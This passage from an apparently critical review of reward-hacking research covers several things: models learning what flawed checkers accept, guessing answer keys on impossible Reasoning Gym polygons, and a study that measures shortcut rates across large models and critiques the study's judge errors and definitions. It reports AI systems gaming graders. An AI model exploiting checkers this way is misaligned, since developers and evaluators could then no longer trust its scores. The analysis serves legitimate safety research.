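Which strategy benefits more should depend on whether thinking about the checker earns reward that thinking about the puzzle doesn't. With a sound checker and a clear prompt, it earns little extra. With Reasoning Gym's impossible polygons, a model earns the reward by guessing what the answer key contains, not by pointing out that the polygon is impossible. Other defects reward different wrong answers, so a habit learned on one doesn't help with the next, but working out what the checker accepts could help with many of them.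 If the prediction is right, scattered errors in a large collection could reinforce this general strategy, and an audit of each task would miss that harm.

This remains a prediction because Zeng and colleagues measured accuracy on new tasks, not sensitivity to the grader. A direct test would train copies of one model on 1, 16 and 256 environments with the same number of rollouts, using sound checkers for one set of copies and flawed checkers for another. It would then apply the method of Højmark and colleagues to each copy.

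### Small models, built-in flaws and unclear prompts

There are good reasons to doubt that the training experiments are strong evidence about hacking elsewhere. Most of the puzzle experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, and researchers had often designed the flaw to be exploitable. The objection about size doesn't apply to the work on o3, but the checkpoints studied there had no safety training. Redwood Research's two reward-hacking models had been trained on tasks that rewarded editing the tests. Neither result shows how often a released model cheats.

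*Right Answer, Wrong Method* avoids both problems by studying eleven large models on existing science questions with no planted flaws. It counts a correct answer as a hack if the solution replaces the step the question was meant to test with guessing, searching or a formula recalled without derivation. Three language models judged the solutions by majority vote, and no model judged its own. They flagged 2.2% of solutions on textbook problems, 28.3% on competition problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult questions. Among answers marked correct on the two harder sets, the share flagged ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1. Weaker models took shortcuts more often when they couldn't solve a problem properly.

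The exact rates are doubtful. On 300 solutions labeled by experts, the judges flagged 17% of the clean ones and missed 39% of the hacks. The paper treats its rates as lower bounds because misses outnumbered false alarms in that sample. But with those error rates, false alarms would outnumber misses whenever fewer than about 30% of solutions were hacks. The judges flagged only 12% of Kimi K3's solutions and 14% of Gemini's, so those rates could be too high. False alarms must be rarer on textbook problems, where the judges flagged almost nothing.

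The definition is also debatable. In the paper's main example, a model must find six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. It takes the sixth root, tests nearby numbers and multiplies the primes it finds until the product matches. The paper calls this a hack because the model searched instead of deriving the answer. But every whole number has only one prime factorization, so the matching product proves the answer is right.

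The paper's suggestion that RLVR encourages these shortcuts is a conjecture, and its comparison of model versions provides little support for the idea. The share of flagged solutions fell from 49.5% to 37.0% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, and from 20.7% to 13.4% across three versions of Gemini Pro. For Claude Opus, it fell from 50.3% to 20.4% over three versions and then rose to 35.2%. AI companies were expanding reinforcement learning during this period, so the declines are evidence against a simple link between more RLVR and more shortcuts. RLVR could still have encouraged shortcuts while other changes in training reduced them by more.

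Unclear instructions explain part of the behaviour. The standard prompt didn't say that a guess was unacceptable. When the researchers gave the three strongest models in their original set instructions against shortcuts and allowed them to give up, the results changed considerably:

| | Standard prompt | Strictest instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions flagged as shortcuts | 22.3% | 6.9% |
| Correct answers | 41.5% | 33.3% |
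| Correct answers without a shortcut | 34.7% | 31.3% |
| Gave up | 0% | 22.5% |

The drop in shortcuts is evidence against the most extreme version of reward-seeking, because a model trying to get every possible mark would have kept guessing. The models didn't replace the lost answers with proper derivations, which suggests that they had mostly taken shortcuts on problems they couldn't otherwise solve, the same fallback seen on the train puzzles. However, the instructions don't fully separate obedience from a milder pursuit of reward. One of the four versions tested told the models how their solutions would be graded, and a model seeking a good grade would have followed that version too.
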